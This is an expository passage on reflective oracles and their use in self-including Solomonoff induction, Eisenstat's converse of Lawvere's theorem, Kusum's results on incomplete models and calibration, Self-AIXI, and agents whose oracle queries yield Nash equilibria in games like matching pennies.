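Kakutani's theorem covers only finite-dimensional spaces, but Ky Fan extended it in 1952 to a class of infinite-dimensional spaces that includes this one. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) works through the conditions in detail. It also proves that the space has a suitable notion of distance, so the proof can test closedness with sequences. By Fan's theorem, some point (query, eval) is one of its own permitted updates.

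It remains to show that this fixed point is a reflective oracle. Let the oracle answer 1 to (M, p) with probability query(M, p). By the update rule, its answers are correct if eval(M) really is M's probability of returning 1. To prove that, consider what M does within T steps. For every T, eval(M) is at least the probability that M has returned 1 by then, and at most 1 minus the probability that it has returned 0 by then. For T = 0 this only means that eval(M) lies between 0 and 1. The rules for eval then extend the bounds from T steps to T + 1, because M's value is an average of the values of the machines it can become. As T grows, we get

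P(M returns 1) ≤ eval(M) ≤ 1 − P(M returns 0).

If M halts with probability 1 and returns 0 or 1, the two bounds on eval(M) are equal, so eval(M) is the probability that M returns 1. This completes the proof.

The proof doesn't show how to find the oracle, and Leike notes that it relies on the axiom of choice. Fallenstein and colleagues give a more elementary argument for finite sets of queries, provided that each machine calls the oracle at most B times and only on queries in the set. They translate n such queries into a game with n(2B + 1) players, and any Nash equilibrium gives suitable answer probabilities.

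### Machines that may never halt

The two conditions apply only to machines that are certain to halt, and no general procedure identifies those machines. The inequality at the end of the proof suggests a stronger version that covers every machine. Here each machine M has a *cutoff* q, which lies between the probability that M returns 1 and the probability that it does not return 0. The oracle answers 1 at thresholds below q, answers 0 at thresholds above q, and may randomise at q.

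For example, suppose a machine returns 1 with probability 0.5, returns 0 with probability 0.2, and runs forever with probability 0.3. The cutoff can be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.8. If it is 0.6, the oracle answers as it would for a machine that always halts and returns 1 with probability 0.6. In effect, the oracle has assigned 0.1 of the probability of running forever to the output 1 and 0.2 to the output 0. Kusum calls the resulting distribution the *completion* of the machine. If a machine always halts, the cutoff is the probability that it returns 1.

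Leike's definition is looser. It fixes the answers below 0.5 and above 0.8 but lets the oracle answer in any way at thresholds between them. The oracle could then answer 0 at 0.6 and 1 at 0.7, although no probability is both at most 0.6 and at least 0.7. Wyeth and colleagues call the stricter kind, which has a single cutoff, a *step reflective oracle*. The existence proof produces this kind, with q = eval(M).

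Wyeth and colleagues also extend the definition to machines with more than two possible outputs. The oracle then has a cutoff for each output, and the cutoffs must add up to 1. If a machine returns a, b or c with probability 0.2 each and otherwise runs forever, the oracle has to divide the remaining 0.4 among the three. The proof stays almost the same, since lists of probabilities that add up to 1 also form a convex set. *Multibit reflective oracles* (Fallenstein, 2015) covers machines that print long strings of bits and allows queries about how likely the output is to begin with a given string.

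No oracle can always report correctly whether a machine with access to it runs forever, though it would be simpler if one could. As Fallenstein explains, we could write a machine that queries the oracle about whether the machine itself runs forever, and then runs forever exactly when the oracle answers no.

Letting such an oracle answer randomly would not make it possible. Suppose it must answer yes if a machine runs forever with probability greater than 1/2, must answer no if the probability is less than 1/2, and may randomise if it is exactly 1/2. Consider a machine that keeps asking the oracle about itself until it gets a yes, and then halts. If the oracle has any chance of answering yes, the machine halts with probability 1, so the oracle should always answer no. But if the oracle always answers no, the machine runs forever, so the oracle should always answer yes. The oracle may not randomise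 in either case, because the probability that the machine runs forever is 0 in the first and 1 in the second.

The same trick does not produce a contradiction with a reflective oracle. Suppose a machine M queries the oracle on (M, 1/2) until it gets a 1, and then returns 0. If the oracle had any chance of answering 1, M would return 0 with probability 1, which would require the oracle to always answer 0. The oracle must therefore always answer 0. M then runs forever, so the oracle can assign it any cutoff up to 1/2, which makes the answer 0 acceptable.

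### Attempts to contradict the oracle

The existence theorem covers every machine, so every attempt to contradict a reflective oracle fails. How it fails depends on whether the machine limits the number of oracle calls it makes.

A machine gains nothing by repeating its query to average out the oracle's randomness. Suppose a machine M puts the query (M, 1/2) to the oracle 10,001 times and returns the opposite of the majority answer. If the oracle answered 1 with probability 0.49, the majority would be 0 about 98% of the time. M would then return 1 that often, so the oracle should always have answered 1. Even a slight imbalance is therefore inconsistent. But if the oracle answers 1 with probability exactly 1/2, the majority is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and M returns 1 half the time, which is consistent with the oracle's answers.

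The general reason is continuity. With three calls instead of 10,001, the machine returns 1 with probability

1 − 3x² + 2x³,

where x is the probability that the oracle answers 1. Fallenstein and colleagues point out that for any machine with a fixed limit on its calls, we can list every way the calls could turn out and write the probability as a polynomial in the oracle's answer probabilities. More calls can make the polynomial steeper but can't make it jump. If the three-call machine asks about the threshold 0.9 instead of 1/2, an oracle that answers 1 with probability of about 0.196 makes the machine return 1 with probability 0.9.

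Without a limit on the calls, behaviour can jump. Suppose the machine repeats the query (M, 1/2) until the share of 1s is clearly different from 1/2, then returns the opposite of the majority answer. We can set the margins so that the machine is certain to stop if x differs from 1/2 and stops with probability at most 5% if x is 1/2. If x were below 1/2, the machine would return 1 at least 95% of the time, which would require x = 1. Similarly, any value above 1/2 would require x = 0. So x must be 1/2, and the machine then runs forever at least 95% of the time. Most of its probability is therefore missing, so the oracle can set the cutoff at 1/2.

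Another strategy targets the exception that lets the oracle answer at random, which applies only if a machine's probability of returning 1 exactly equals the threshold. A machine could look for this equality and then break it. Let M return 1 as soon as it has established that its own probability of returning 1 is exactly 1/2. M asks the oracle about 1/4 and 3/4, then about 3/8 and 5/8, and continues with thresholds ever closer to 1/2. After 20 rounds, it may have established that the probability is within a millionth of 1/2, but it still can't rule out 1/2 plus a billionth. As Wyeth and colleagues explain, each answer halves the range of possible values but never narrows it to a single value, so M never halts.

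This machine still runs forever if we add two rules: it returns 1 if an answer ever shows that its probability of returning 1 is below 1/2, and it returns 0 if an answer shows that this probability is above 1/2. If the cutoff were below 1/2, the machine would eventually receive an answer showing this and return 1 for certain, so the cutoff would be wrong. A cutoff above 1/2 would also be wrong, because the machine would return 0 for certain. The cutoff must therefore be exactly 1/2. The oracle then answers 1 at every threshold below 1/2 and 0 at every threshold above it, so neither rule ever applies.

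A machine can sometimes establish much faster that the cutoff exactly equals the threshold by repeating a query. If the oracle gives different answers to the same query, the two must be equal, since the oracle may not randomise anywhere else. Suppose a machine M queries the oracle twice on (M, 1/2), returns 0 if both answers are 1, and returns 1 otherwise. If the oracle answers 1 with probability x, M returns 1 with probability 1 − x², so x must be 1/√2, or about 0.707. The two answers differ in about 41% of runs. In those runs, M returns 1 even though the differing answers show that its overall probability of returning 1 is exactly 1/2. This is consistent because the overall probability also includes the runs in which the answers agree.

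If the machine instead repeats the query until it has received both answers and then returns 1, it never halts, because the oracle always gives the same answer. If x were strictly between 0 and 1, the machine would return 1 with probability 1, and the oracle would then have to answer 1 every time, contradicting x < 1.

### The converse of Lawvere's theorem

Lawvere's theorem shows that if the elements of a set can name all the functions from that set to Y, then every function from Y to itself has a fixed point. Continuous functions from [0, 1] to itself have fixed points, so the converse question is whether the elements of some set can name all the functions in a suitable class from that set to [0, 1]. Sam Eisenstat's *Reflective oracles as a solution to the converse Lawvere problem* (2017) gives a positive answer for functions that programs can compute with a reflective oracle.

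Let A be the set of program texts, and fix a reflective oracle O. A function g from A to [0, 1] is *O-computable* if some program with access to O always halts and returns 1 with probability g(n) on every input n. The natural name for g is the text of that program, but a naming scheme has to assign a function to every text, including the texts of programs that sometimes run forever.

By the diagonal argument, no procedure can repair every ordinary program so that the repaired version always halts and agrees with the original wherever the original halts. If one could, we could write a program that takes any program's text, runs the repaired version of that program on the text, and returns the opposite answer. Given its own text, this program would halt, so its answer would have to both match and be the opposite of its repaired version's answer.

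With a reflective oracle, such a repair is possible. The repaired program starts with the interval from 0 to 1. In each round, it asks the oracle whether the original program returns 1 with probability above the interval's midpoint, and it also flips a fair coin:

1. If the oracle answers 1, the program returns 1 on heads and keeps the upper half of the interval on tails.
2. If the oracle answers 0, the program returns 0 on heads and keeps the lower half on tails.

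Each round has a 1/2 chance of being the last, so the repaired program halts with probability 1, after two rounds on average. It returns 1 with probability equal to the original program's cutoff. For example, if the cutoff is 0.7, the first three answers are 1, 0 and 1. The first round then contributes 1/2 to the chance of returning 1, the third contributes 1/8, and later rounds bring the total to 0.7. The repaired program never runs the original. If the original halts with certainty, its probabilities don't change; otherwise, the oracle supplies the missing probability.

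Every text now names an O-computable function from texts to [0, 1], and every such function has a name. The post compares this with Turing's universal machine, which can run every ordinary program but must run forever on some inputs. Replying to a comment, Eisenstat agreed that the result is a universal-machine property. The name "converse Lawvere" came from a topological version of the question, which the post leaves open.

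The diagonal construction now produces a fixed point instead of a contradiction. For each text n, let p be the probability that the repaired version of n returns 1 on input n. The function that assigns 1 − p to each n has a name, and its value on its own name is 1/2. The same method gives the correct forecast for the weaker contrarian box. A program can sample its own output by running the repaired version of itself, then return 1 with probability 0.3 if the sample is 1 and 0.9 if it is 0. Its probability p of returning 1 satisfies p = 0.9 − 0.6p, so p = 0.5625. The strict contrarian's reaction function would still cause a contradiction, but no program can apply it to its own probability. The program would have to determine whether that probability is below 1/2, and the oracle may answer at random when it is exactly 1/2.

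Eisenstat also uses the result to derive Brouwer's fixed-point theorem from Lawvere's argument. He acknowledges that the derivation is circular because the proof that reflective oracles exist uses Kakutani's generalisation of Brouwer's theorem.

### Existence without uniqueness

There are many reflective oracles, and their answers can differ. Let M return whatever the oracle answers to the query (M, 1/2). If the oracle always answers 1, M always returns 1, so the answer is correct. The same holds for 0. The oracle may also answer by flipping a fair coin, and the definition doesn't single out any of these three options.

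Machines that never halt leave even more freedom. Wyeth and colleagues show that if the machines in a group query the oracle only about machines in that group, we can extend any acceptable answers about them to a complete reflective oracle. A machine that never halts and never calls the oracle forms such a group by itself. Any cutoffs are acceptable for it, and we can choose the cutoff for each input separately. Every probability distribution over infinite binary sequences is therefore computable with some reflective oracle. No single oracle makes all of them computable, because there are only countably many machines.

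Those free cutoffs could even encode which ordinary programs halt. This is consistent with the corollary in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) that reflective oracles are not halting oracles, because the corollary only rules out a program that would solve the halting problem with every reflective oracle.

The existence theorem establishes that infinitely many equations have a joint solution. Leike notes that no program can compute a reflective oracle, although a program can approximate at least one in the limit.

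## Universal predictors that include themselves among their hypotheses

A reflective oracle answers questions about a program whose text we already have, but a predictor usually has only data and has to learn which process is producing them. *Solomonoff induction*, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964, does this by predicting with a mixture of all programs that gives shorter programs more weight. Ordinary Solomonoff induction can't include itself among the processes it might be observing, but a version with a reflective oracle can.

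### Mixtures and dominance

The data are a sequence of bits, and before each bit the predictor announces the probability that it will be 1. A hypothesis μ gives every finite string x a probability μ(x) that the sequence begins with x. If hypothesis μᵢ has weight wᵢ, and the weights add up to at most 1, the mixture is

ξ(x) = Σ wᵢ μᵢ(x).

The forecast after seeing x is ξ(x1)/ξ(x), where x1 means x followed by a 1.

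Suppose there are only three hypotheses: "always 1" with weight 1/2, "1 and 0 alternate, starting with 1" with weight 1/4, and a fair coin with weight 1/4. The predicted probability that the first bit is 1 is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 = 7/8. If the first bit is 1, the probability of another 1 falls to 9/14, or about 0.64, because the alternating hypothesis now predicts a 0. A second 1 eliminates that hypothesis, and the probability that the third bit is 1 rises to 17/18.

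The sum for ξ(x) contains the term wᵢμᵢ(x), and no term is negative, so

ξ(x) ≥ wᵢ μᵢ(x)

for every string x. This property is called *dominance*. It limits how much worse the mixture can do than any of its hypotheses. To measure this we use the *log loss*, which is −log₂ of the probability the predictor gave to the bit that occurred. A forecast of 1/2 costs 1 bit whatever happens, and giving only 1/4 to the bit that occurs costs 2 bits. The conditional probabilities multiply along the sequence, so the losses add up to −log₂ ξ(x). If a hypothesis has weight 2^−K, the mixture's total loss therefore exceeds the hypothesis's by at most K bits.

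Sterkenburg (2026) explains in *Solomonoff Induction* that this bound holds on every sequence, however long. If 1 and 0 alternate for a million steps, the alternating hypothesis loses nothing, and the mixture loses at most 2 bits in total. If the data really come from one of the hypotheses, the mixture's forecasts converge to the true probabilities with probability 1. The expected sum of squared differences between the forecasts and the true probabilities is at most (K ln 2)/2, or about 0.35K.

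Solomonoff's weights depend on the programming language, since a program that is short in one language may be long in another. Advocates often say that the method's preference for short programs justifies Occam's razor. Sterkenburg is sceptical, because dominance is the property that provably makes the method reliable, and it is unclear what simplicity adds. The proof above supports him, since it works for any positive weights.

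### Putnam's two conditions

Let the hypotheses be all the probability measures that programs can compute. There are only countably many programs, so we can give each measure a positive weight. The resulting mixture dominates them all, but no program can compute it.

The reason goes back to Hilary Putnam's criticism of Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic. According to *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine* (Sterkenburg, 2018), Putnam took Carnap to be trying to specify a "universal learning machine". In 1963 Putnam argued that such a machine would have to meet two incompatible conditions: its forecasts must converge to the right answer on every sequence that a program can generate, and a program must be able to compute those forecasts.

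For any predictor that meets the second condition, we can write a program that repeatedly computes the predictor's next forecast and prints a bit to which the predictor gives a probability of at most 1/2. The predictor loses at least 1 bit at every step, so it never converges on this sequence. The hypothesis that consists of this program loses nothing.

Oakes and Dawid used the same argument to show that some sequence of outcomes can defeat a deterministic forecaster. The lesson here is different, because Putnam's sequence is also a pattern that a universal learner ought to find. A short program containing the predictor's code produces it.

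### Programs that may stop producing output

A program could compute the mixture if it could list exactly the programs that always produce another bit, but no program can do that. Solomonoff avoided this problem by admitting programs that may stop producing output, and Leonid Levin later made the approach rigorous. Suppose we feed fair coin flips to a universal machine as its program, and let M(x) be the probability that its output begins with x. A particular program of n bits comes up with probability 2^−n, so shorter programs get more weight.

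M is a *semimeasure*, which means that M(x0) + M(x1) may be less than M(x). For example, a program that prints 11 and then runs forever without printing anything more contributes to M(11) but not to M(110) or M(111). We can approximate M(x) from below by trying more and more coin sequences for longer and longer and adding up the probabilities of those whose output begins with x. M dominates every semimeasure that programs can approximate from below, and M is itself one of them, so at first sight this predictor includes itself among its hypotheses.

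However, M gives the probabilities of whole strings, and the forecast that 1 comes after x is the ratio M(x1)/M(x). As the approximations of M(x1) and M(x) increase, their ratio can go up or down, so this method doesn't approximate the forecast from below.

Sterkenburg gives a short proof that no program can approximate M's forecasts from below. Suppose one could. It could then write 1s until an approximation shows that the forecast of another 1 is above 1/2, write a 0 instead, and go back to writing 1s. It can't write 1s forever, because that would produce a computable sequence, on which M's forecast of another 1 converges to 1 and so eventually triggers a 0. The program therefore writes infinitely many 0s, and before each one the forecast of a 1 was above 1/2. This means M's forecasts don't converge to the correct bits on this computable sequence, which contradicts dominance.

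M's forecasts are only *limit computable*. A program can produce guesses that approach the forecast, but we cannot tell when the guesses have settled. A process that reads M's forecasts and does the opposite is therefore not among M's hypotheses, so dominance does not guarantee that M will predict it well.

If the hypotheses can use an oracle for the halting problem, they can compute M's forecasts but not those of the new mixture over them. That mixture also has to cover programs that use the oracle and may stop producing output, and computing its forecasts takes a stronger oracle. Kusum notes that the same gap appears with every deterministic oracle.

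| Oracle available to the hypotheses | Oracle needed to compute the mixture's forecasts |
|---|---|
| None | Halting oracle for ordinary programs |
| Halting oracle for ordinary programs | Halting oracle for programs that use the first one |
| Reflective oracle | The same reflective oracle |

Sterkenburg concludes that if we insist on both of Putnam's conditions, there is no universal prediction method. He also doubts that limit computability is a useful compromise. Anyone who uses such a predictor must decide when to stop refining a forecast and announce it. If a program can make that decision, the resulting predictor is computable, and Putnam's argument applies to it. Otherwise, we could never have carried out the method.

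### A pattern that ordinary Solomonoff induction fails to learn

The gap between M and its forecasts also affects simple patterns that involve no contrary process. In one such pattern, every even-numbered bit repeats the bit before it, while the odd-numbered bits can be anything. A predictor should still learn to forecast the even-numbered bits if no program generates the odd-numbered ones. Learning to classify images is similar, since the labels may follow a rule although nobody has a model of which image comes next.

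Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011), in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits*, constructed a sequence of this kind on which M's forecasts of the even bits don't converge to 1. They used M's own probabilities to choose the other bits. The construction starts from a number n and an empty string z:

1. Approximate M from below until M(zb) exceeds 2^−n for one of the two possible next bits b.
2. Add the opposite bit to z and return to step 1.

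Each added bit rules out continuations with a total probability of more than 2^−n, so the string can grow fewer than 2^n times. When it stops growing, M(z0) and M(z1) are both at most 2^−n. But M(z) is much larger, because a short program that contains only n and these two steps will print z. Writing n takes at most about 2 log₂ n bits, so M(z) is at least about 1/n², up to a constant factor. For n = 30, M(z) is then about 1/900, and M(z0) and M(z1) together are at most 2 in a billion. After z, M therefore puts nearly all of its probability on programs that have stopped, and only about two in a million, again up to a constant factor, on there being another bit.

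Lattimore and colleagues join such strings for larger and larger n, then write every bit twice. M gives the repeated bit a probability below some fixed number less than 1 at infinitely many even positions, however long the pattern has held. M assigns the missing probability to the sequence ending, not to the wrong bit.

We can repair this by *normalising* M, which means dividing its forecasts for 0 and 1 by their sum so that they add up to 1. Lattimore and colleagues proved that the normalised predictor eventually learns every pattern of this kind, provided that a program can always determine whether the pattern applies to the next bit and, if so, what that bit must be. They left open whether it also learns patterns that fix only a probability, such as "each even bit repeats the one before it 80% of the time". Normalising doesn't put the predictor among its own hypotheses, because its forecasts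 are still only limit computable.

### Closing the gap with a reflective oracle

In *Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI*, Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor (2015) let the hypotheses use a reflective oracle O. A hypothesis is any program with access to O that takes the string so far and returns the next bit. Some of these programs run forever on some strings, but the repaired program from Eisenstat's converse of Lawvere's theorem can sample a completion of each one. Every program therefore gives a proper probability measure, and there is no need to work out which programs always return a bit.

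The predictor is also a program with access to O. Given a string x, it works as follows:

1. Draw a program at random, with short programs more likely, and let N be its repaired version.
2. Accept N with a probability equal to the probability that N would have produced x. Otherwise return to step 1.
3. Run N on x and return the result.

For step 2, the predictor can run N on the empty string, then on the first bit of x, and so on, and accept N only if its outputs reproduce every bit of x. With the three hypotheses from the earlier example and x = 1, the predictor always accepts the first two but the coin only half the time. It then returns 1 with probability 9/14, the same as the mixture's forecast. The search for an acceptable N ends with probability 1, because the coin has some chance of reproducing any string.

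This procedure always halts and uses only coins, programs and O, so it can draw itself in step 1. Other hypotheses can also call it, or use O to approximate its forecast to any precision by repeated halving. Fallenstein and colleagues state that its forecasts converge to the true probabilities in every environment that a program with access to O can generate, including environments that contain the predictor.

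Relative to O, the predictor meets both of Putnam's conditions. His diagonal program would need to determine which bit has a probability of at most 1/2, and when the forecast is exactly 1/2, the oracle may answer at random. The program then generates a random sequence, and 1/2 can be a correct forecast for its next bit. But the second condition still fails in Putnam's original sense, because no ordinary program can compute O. As Fallenstein and colleagues acknowledge, reflective oracles don't exist in the real world, and real predictors will have to be uncertain about mathematical facts when they predict one another.

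### The contrary environment

Fallenstein and colleagues illustrate their theorem with an environment that outputs whichever bit the predictor considers less likely. Call it E. After a history x it returns

1 − O(predictor, x, 1/2),

so it prints 0 if the oracle answers that the forecast is above 1/2, and 1 if the oracle answers that it is below. They give 1/2 as the solution. We can derive a more precise result from dominance. If E has weight 2^−K in the mixture, which corresponds to a program of K bits, then with probability 1 the forecast is *exactly* 1/2 at all but finitely many steps, and the expected number of exceptions is at most K.

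Let p be the forecast that the next bit is 1. There are three cases:

- If p > 1/2, the oracle always answers 1 and E prints 0. The predictor gave this bit a probability below 1/2, so it loses more than 1 bit. As a hypothesis, E gave the bit probability 1 and loses nothing.
- If p < 1/2, E prints 1, and the losses are the same as in the first case.
- If p = 1/2, the predictor loses exactly 1 bit. E prints 1 with some probability q, which depends on how the oracle randomises. The expected loss of E as a hypothesis is −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q), which is at most 1 bit.

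On average, then, the predictor's loss is over 1 bit larger than E's at each exception and at least as large as E's at every other step. By dominance, the total difference is at most K bits, so the expected number of exceptions is at most K. Since this expected number is finite, the probability of infinitely many exceptions is zero.

The bound on squared differences gives a looser limit that is consistent with the first. At each exception the forecast differs from E's probability by more than 1/2, so the squared difference is more than 1/4. The expected sum of the squared differences is at most (K ln 2)/2, so the expected number of exceptions is at most 2K ln 2, or about 1.4K. For a program of 200 bits, the first limit is 200 exceptions and the second is about 277.

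The weights show how the forecast reaches 1/2. Let w be the share of the total weight that E has after the history x, and let r be the combined forecast of the other hypotheses, so that

p = wq + (1 − w)r.

Suppose w = 0.01 and r = 0.7. Then p lies between 0.693 and 0.703 whatever q is. Since p is above 1/2, E prints 0, which makes q = 0 and p = 0.693. The predictor gave the 0 a probability of 0.307, so E's share of the weight more than triples, and every exception at least doubles it.

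Once w is at least 1/2, the forecast p must be 1/2. If p were above 1/2, q would be 0, and p would equal (1 − w)r, which is at most 1/2. The same reasoning excludes a forecast below 1/2. For example, with w = 0.8 and r = 0.7, the equation 0.5 = 0.8q + 0.14 gives q = 0.45. E then prints 1 only 45% of the time, although the forecast is 1/2, because the oracle's weighting has to offset the other hypotheses. By the convergence theorem, q tends to 1/2 as the data accumulate.

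### Hypotheses built from the predictor's own forecasts

Kusum's paper, dated August 2026, studies what else follows when hypotheses can consult the predictor. It reports on a project for the PIBBSS research fellowship, mentored by Cole Wyeth and Aram Ebtekar. To prove nearly all of the paper's results about prediction, Kusum defines a *comparison hypothesis* that takes the predictor's forecasts and changes some of them, shows that this hypothesis belongs to the class, and applies dominance.

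The first step is to prove that the class contains every hypothesis a program can compute from the predictor's forecasts. The program uses O to approximate the forecasts it needs. Because O may answer at random, two approximations of the same forecast can differ, so the program stores the first one and reuses it. By dominance, such a hypothesis can beat the predictor by at most the length of the rule for changing the forecasts, plus a constant.

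For the sequence with repeated bits, the comparison hypothesis forecasts that each even-numbered bit will repeat the one before it, and copies the predictor's forecasts for the odd-numbered bits. The two differ only on the even-numbered bits, where the comparison hypothesis has zero loss. The predictor's total loss on those bits is bounded, so its forecasts there converge to certainty. This argument doesn't work for ordinary Solomonoff induction, because a hypothesis that copies M's forecasts is not in M's class.

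Kusum's main theorem about prediction covers *incomplete models*, which restrict the next bit's probability without fixing it. A computable model gives a lower bound l and an upper bound u after each history. For instance, a model of the weather might require the probability of rain to be at least 0.6 after a wet day and say nothing about other days. Let d be the distance from the predictor's forecast to the interval from l to u, so that d is zero if the forecast is inside. If the true process respects the bounds, the expected sum of d² over all steps is at most

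(K + C)(ln 2)/2,

where K is the length of the shortest program that computes the bounds and C is a constant that depends on the predictor. The distance therefore tends to zero with probability 1, even if no program can generate the data.

To prove this, Kusum uses a comparison hypothesis that moves each forecast to the nearest point of the interval. Suppose the predictor forecasts a 40% chance of rain after a wet day. The comparison hypothesis changes this to 60%. It gains log₂(0.6/0.4), or about 0.58 bits, if it rains, and loses the same amount if it doesn't. The probability of rain is at least 60%, so the average gain is at least 0.117 bits. If K + C is 100 bits, the expected number of times the predictor makes this mistake is at most about 855.

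In 2017, Vanessa Kosoy had already constructed a forecaster that converges to incomplete models of a more general kind. Kusum's theorem covers only computable bounds on the next bit, but it applies to the reflective version of Solomonoff's predictor itself and includes an error bound. An appendix extends it to events that involve the next m bits, with a bound roughly m times as large. The size of C is unknown, so the bound is little help in estimating how much data the predictor needs in practice.

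If l and u are equal wherever a rule applies, and l is 0 and u is 1 elsewhere, the theorem becomes a statement about selected bits, whether the rule fixes the bit itself or only its probability. This answers the question Lattimore and colleagues left open, but only for the reflective predictor. Kusum says it remains unresolved for the ordinary one.

### Calibration on every sequence

The same method gives a form of weak calibration without assumptions about where the data come from. Kusum proves that for any computable weight function w(p) with values from 0 to 1, the weighted average of the predictor's errors tends to zero if the total weight grows without limit. Defensive forecasting is designed to have a similar property, but the mixture that produces the forecasts here was not.

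The comparison hypothesis has the same role as the sceptic in defensive forecasting. Suppose the predictor keeps giving 1 a probability of 0.3, but half of the bits are 1s. A hypothesis that raises 0.3 to 0.405 gains about 0.43 bits on the predictor with each 1 and loses about 0.23 bits with each 0, so it gains about 0.1 bits per forecast on average. After 10,000 forecasts, it would be nearly 1,000 bits ahead. Dominance limits its total lead, so the predictor can't keep making this error indefinitely.

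This result also applies to the strict contrarian box, which the convergence theorem doesn't cover because no program with access to O can imitate the box exactly. Let w(p) be 1 for forecasts up to 0.4 and fall to 0 at 0.45. The box prints 1 after every forecast with positive weight, so each of those errors is at least 0.55 and their weighted average can't tend to zero. The total weight must then be finite, so the predictor forecasts 0.4 or less only finitely often. The same reasoning works for any other distance from 1/2 and for forecasts above 1/2. The forecasts therefore approach 1/2, although each one is wrong by at least 1/2.

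### A predictor that contains its whole class

Any hypothesis that a program can compute from the predictor's forecasts is in the class. Kusum also asks the converse, whether a program can compute every hypothesis in the class from those forecasts. Dominance alone doesn't guarantee this. For any measure that gives every string a positive probability, Kusum constructs another that stays within a factor of 2 of it but that no program can compute from it. The construction encodes the bits of an uncomputable sequence in small changes to the probabilities.

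Kusum uses a similar trick to build a predictor with the desired property. Consider the histories 0, 10, 110, 1110 and so on, each a run of 1s followed by a single 0. No sequence begins with more than one of them, so changing the forecasts at all of these histories affects at most one forecast on any sequence. There are infinitely many of them, enough to assign one to every pair of a hypothesis and a history. If the hypothesis's forecast at its own history is p, the new predictor announces

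1/3 + p/3

at the assigned one. A forecast of 0.7, for example, becomes about 0.567. To recover p, a program multiplies the announced number by 3 and subtracts 1. On any sequence, the new predictor loses at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, more than the original.

This predictor's forecasts therefore contain enough information to compute every hypothesis in the class. Most of that information is in forecasts for histories that will never occur, so someone who sees only the forecasts along the actual sequence can't use it. It isn't known whether the original predictor has the same property, or whether some dominant predictor in the class lacks it.

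### Agents that predict their own actions

An agent that plans ahead also needs to predict its own behaviour. The standard theoretical example of a planning agent is Marcus Hutter's AIXI, which combines Solomonoff induction with planning and chooses actions to maximise its expected total reward. Planning takes a lot of computation. With two possible actions at each step, an agent that looks 20 steps ahead has about a million action sequences to consider.

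In 2023 Catt and colleagues proposed a variant, Self-AIXI, that avoids this search. As *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) describes it, the agent predicts its own future behaviour instead of planning over all sequences of actions. For each action available now, it estimates the reward it would get if it took that action and then behaved as predicted, and it picks the action with the highest estimate. It makes these predictions with a weighted mixture of *policies*, which are rules for choosing an action given the history.

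Catt and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, Self-AIXI's behaviour approaches optimal planning. According to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, this result depends on the agent's predictions about itself converging to what it really does, so the mixture must include the agent's own policy. As with ordinary Solomonoff induction, this requirement is hard to meet. The agent uses the mixture to choose its actions, so its policy may be harder to compute than any policy in the mixture.

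Wyeth and colleagues use reflective oracles to construct a self-predictive agent with consistent beliefs about its own policy, which answers a question that Catt and colleagues posed. They present it as an application of their work on games, in which players must assign positive probability to one another's strategies. But Self-AIXI has one mixture for its own policy and a separate one for everything else, so it does not treat itself as part of its environment. It could predict its own actions correctly and still have no hypothesis in which the environment contains a copy of it.

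## Predictors that forecast one another

An agent may also share its environment with other agents that are trying to predict it. The simplest example is *matching pennies*, in which two players choose heads or tails at the same time. The matcher wins a dollar if the choices are the same, and the mismatcher wins a dollar if they differ.

Suppose both players are deterministic programs with unlimited computing power, and each has the other's source code. Let x be 1 if the matcher plays heads and 0 if it plays tails, and let y be the same for the mismatcher. A matcher that can predict y will play x = y, and a mismatcher that can predict x will play y = 1 − x. If both could predict, x would have to equal 1 − x, which is the equation from the diagonal argument. So they can't both work out the other's move, even though each has all the information. If only one player could predict the other, that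 player would win every round.

Game theorists avoid the problem by letting players randomise. If both play heads with probability 1/2, each can know the other's probabilities without knowing its choice. Neither can do better by changing its own probabilities alone, so the two strategies form a Nash equilibrium. However, classical game theory begins with a list of players and treats them differently from the rest of the world. Fallenstein and colleagues used a reflective oracle to define agents that need no such list, because they model an opponent as an ordinary part of their environment.

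### Choosing with a single query

Their agent has two possible actions, 0 and 1. The world is a program W that takes the agent's action and returns an outcome, and W may run other agents along the way. The agent's utility for an outcome is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how good the outcome is. Let E be a program that runs W once with action 1 and once with action 0, notes the two utilities u₁ and u₀, and returns 1 with probability

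(u₁ − u₀ + 1)/2.

Averaged over any randomness in W, this probability is above 1/2 exactly when action 1 has the higher expected utility. The agent therefore queries the oracle with (E, 1/2) and takes the action it returns. Suppose action 0 earns $20, with utility 1, and action 1 earns $15, with utility 0.75. Then E returns 1 with probability 0.375, so the oracle returns 0 and the agent gets $20.

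If the two actions are equally good, E returns 1 with probability exactly 1/2 and the oracle may answer at random, which is harmless because both actions are optimal. An agent with more actions can compare two of them, then compare the winner with the next, and so on.

The agent gives the oracle E's text rather than running E, so the agent always halts after one call, and other agents can safely run it inside their own models of the world. If the agents instead estimated utilities by running W, two of them could simulate each other forever.

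### From oracles to equilibria

Now let W contain several agents of this kind. When an agent considers an action, it replaces its own output with that action and leaves the other agents' programs unchanged. Fallenstein and colleagues proved that the agents' probabilities of playing 1 form a Nash equilibrium if and only if the oracle is reflective on their queries. Every equilibrium of the game is therefore produced by some reflective oracle.

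For example, suppose the matcher wins $2 from the mismatcher if both play heads, $1 if both play tails, and nothing if they differ. Let action 1 be heads. We can scale the matcher's utilities to 1 for two heads, 1/2 for two tails and 0 for a mismatch. The mismatcher's utilities for the same outcomes are 0, 1/2 and 1. If the opponent plays heads with probability r, the matcher's program E returns 1 with probability 1/4 + 3r/4, and the mismatcher's returns 1 with probability 3/4 − 3r/4.

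| Opponent plays heads with probability | Matcher's E returns 1 with probability | Mismatcher's E returns 1 with probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 1/3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1/2 | 0.625 | 0.375 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

If the mismatcher played heads more than a third of the time, the oracle would always have to answer 1 to the matcher, which would always play heads. The oracle would then always have to answer 0 to the mismatcher, which would never play heads, contradicting the assumption. If the mismatcher played heads less than a third of the time, the matcher would always play tails and the mismatcher would always play heads, which is also a contradiction. So the mismatcher plays heads with probability 1/3. By the same reasoning, the matcher also plays heads with probability 1/3, and it wins an average of 67 cents per round.

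The matcher plays heads only a third of the time, even though matching on heads wins it more than matching on tails. If it played heads more often than that, the mismatcher would always play tails.

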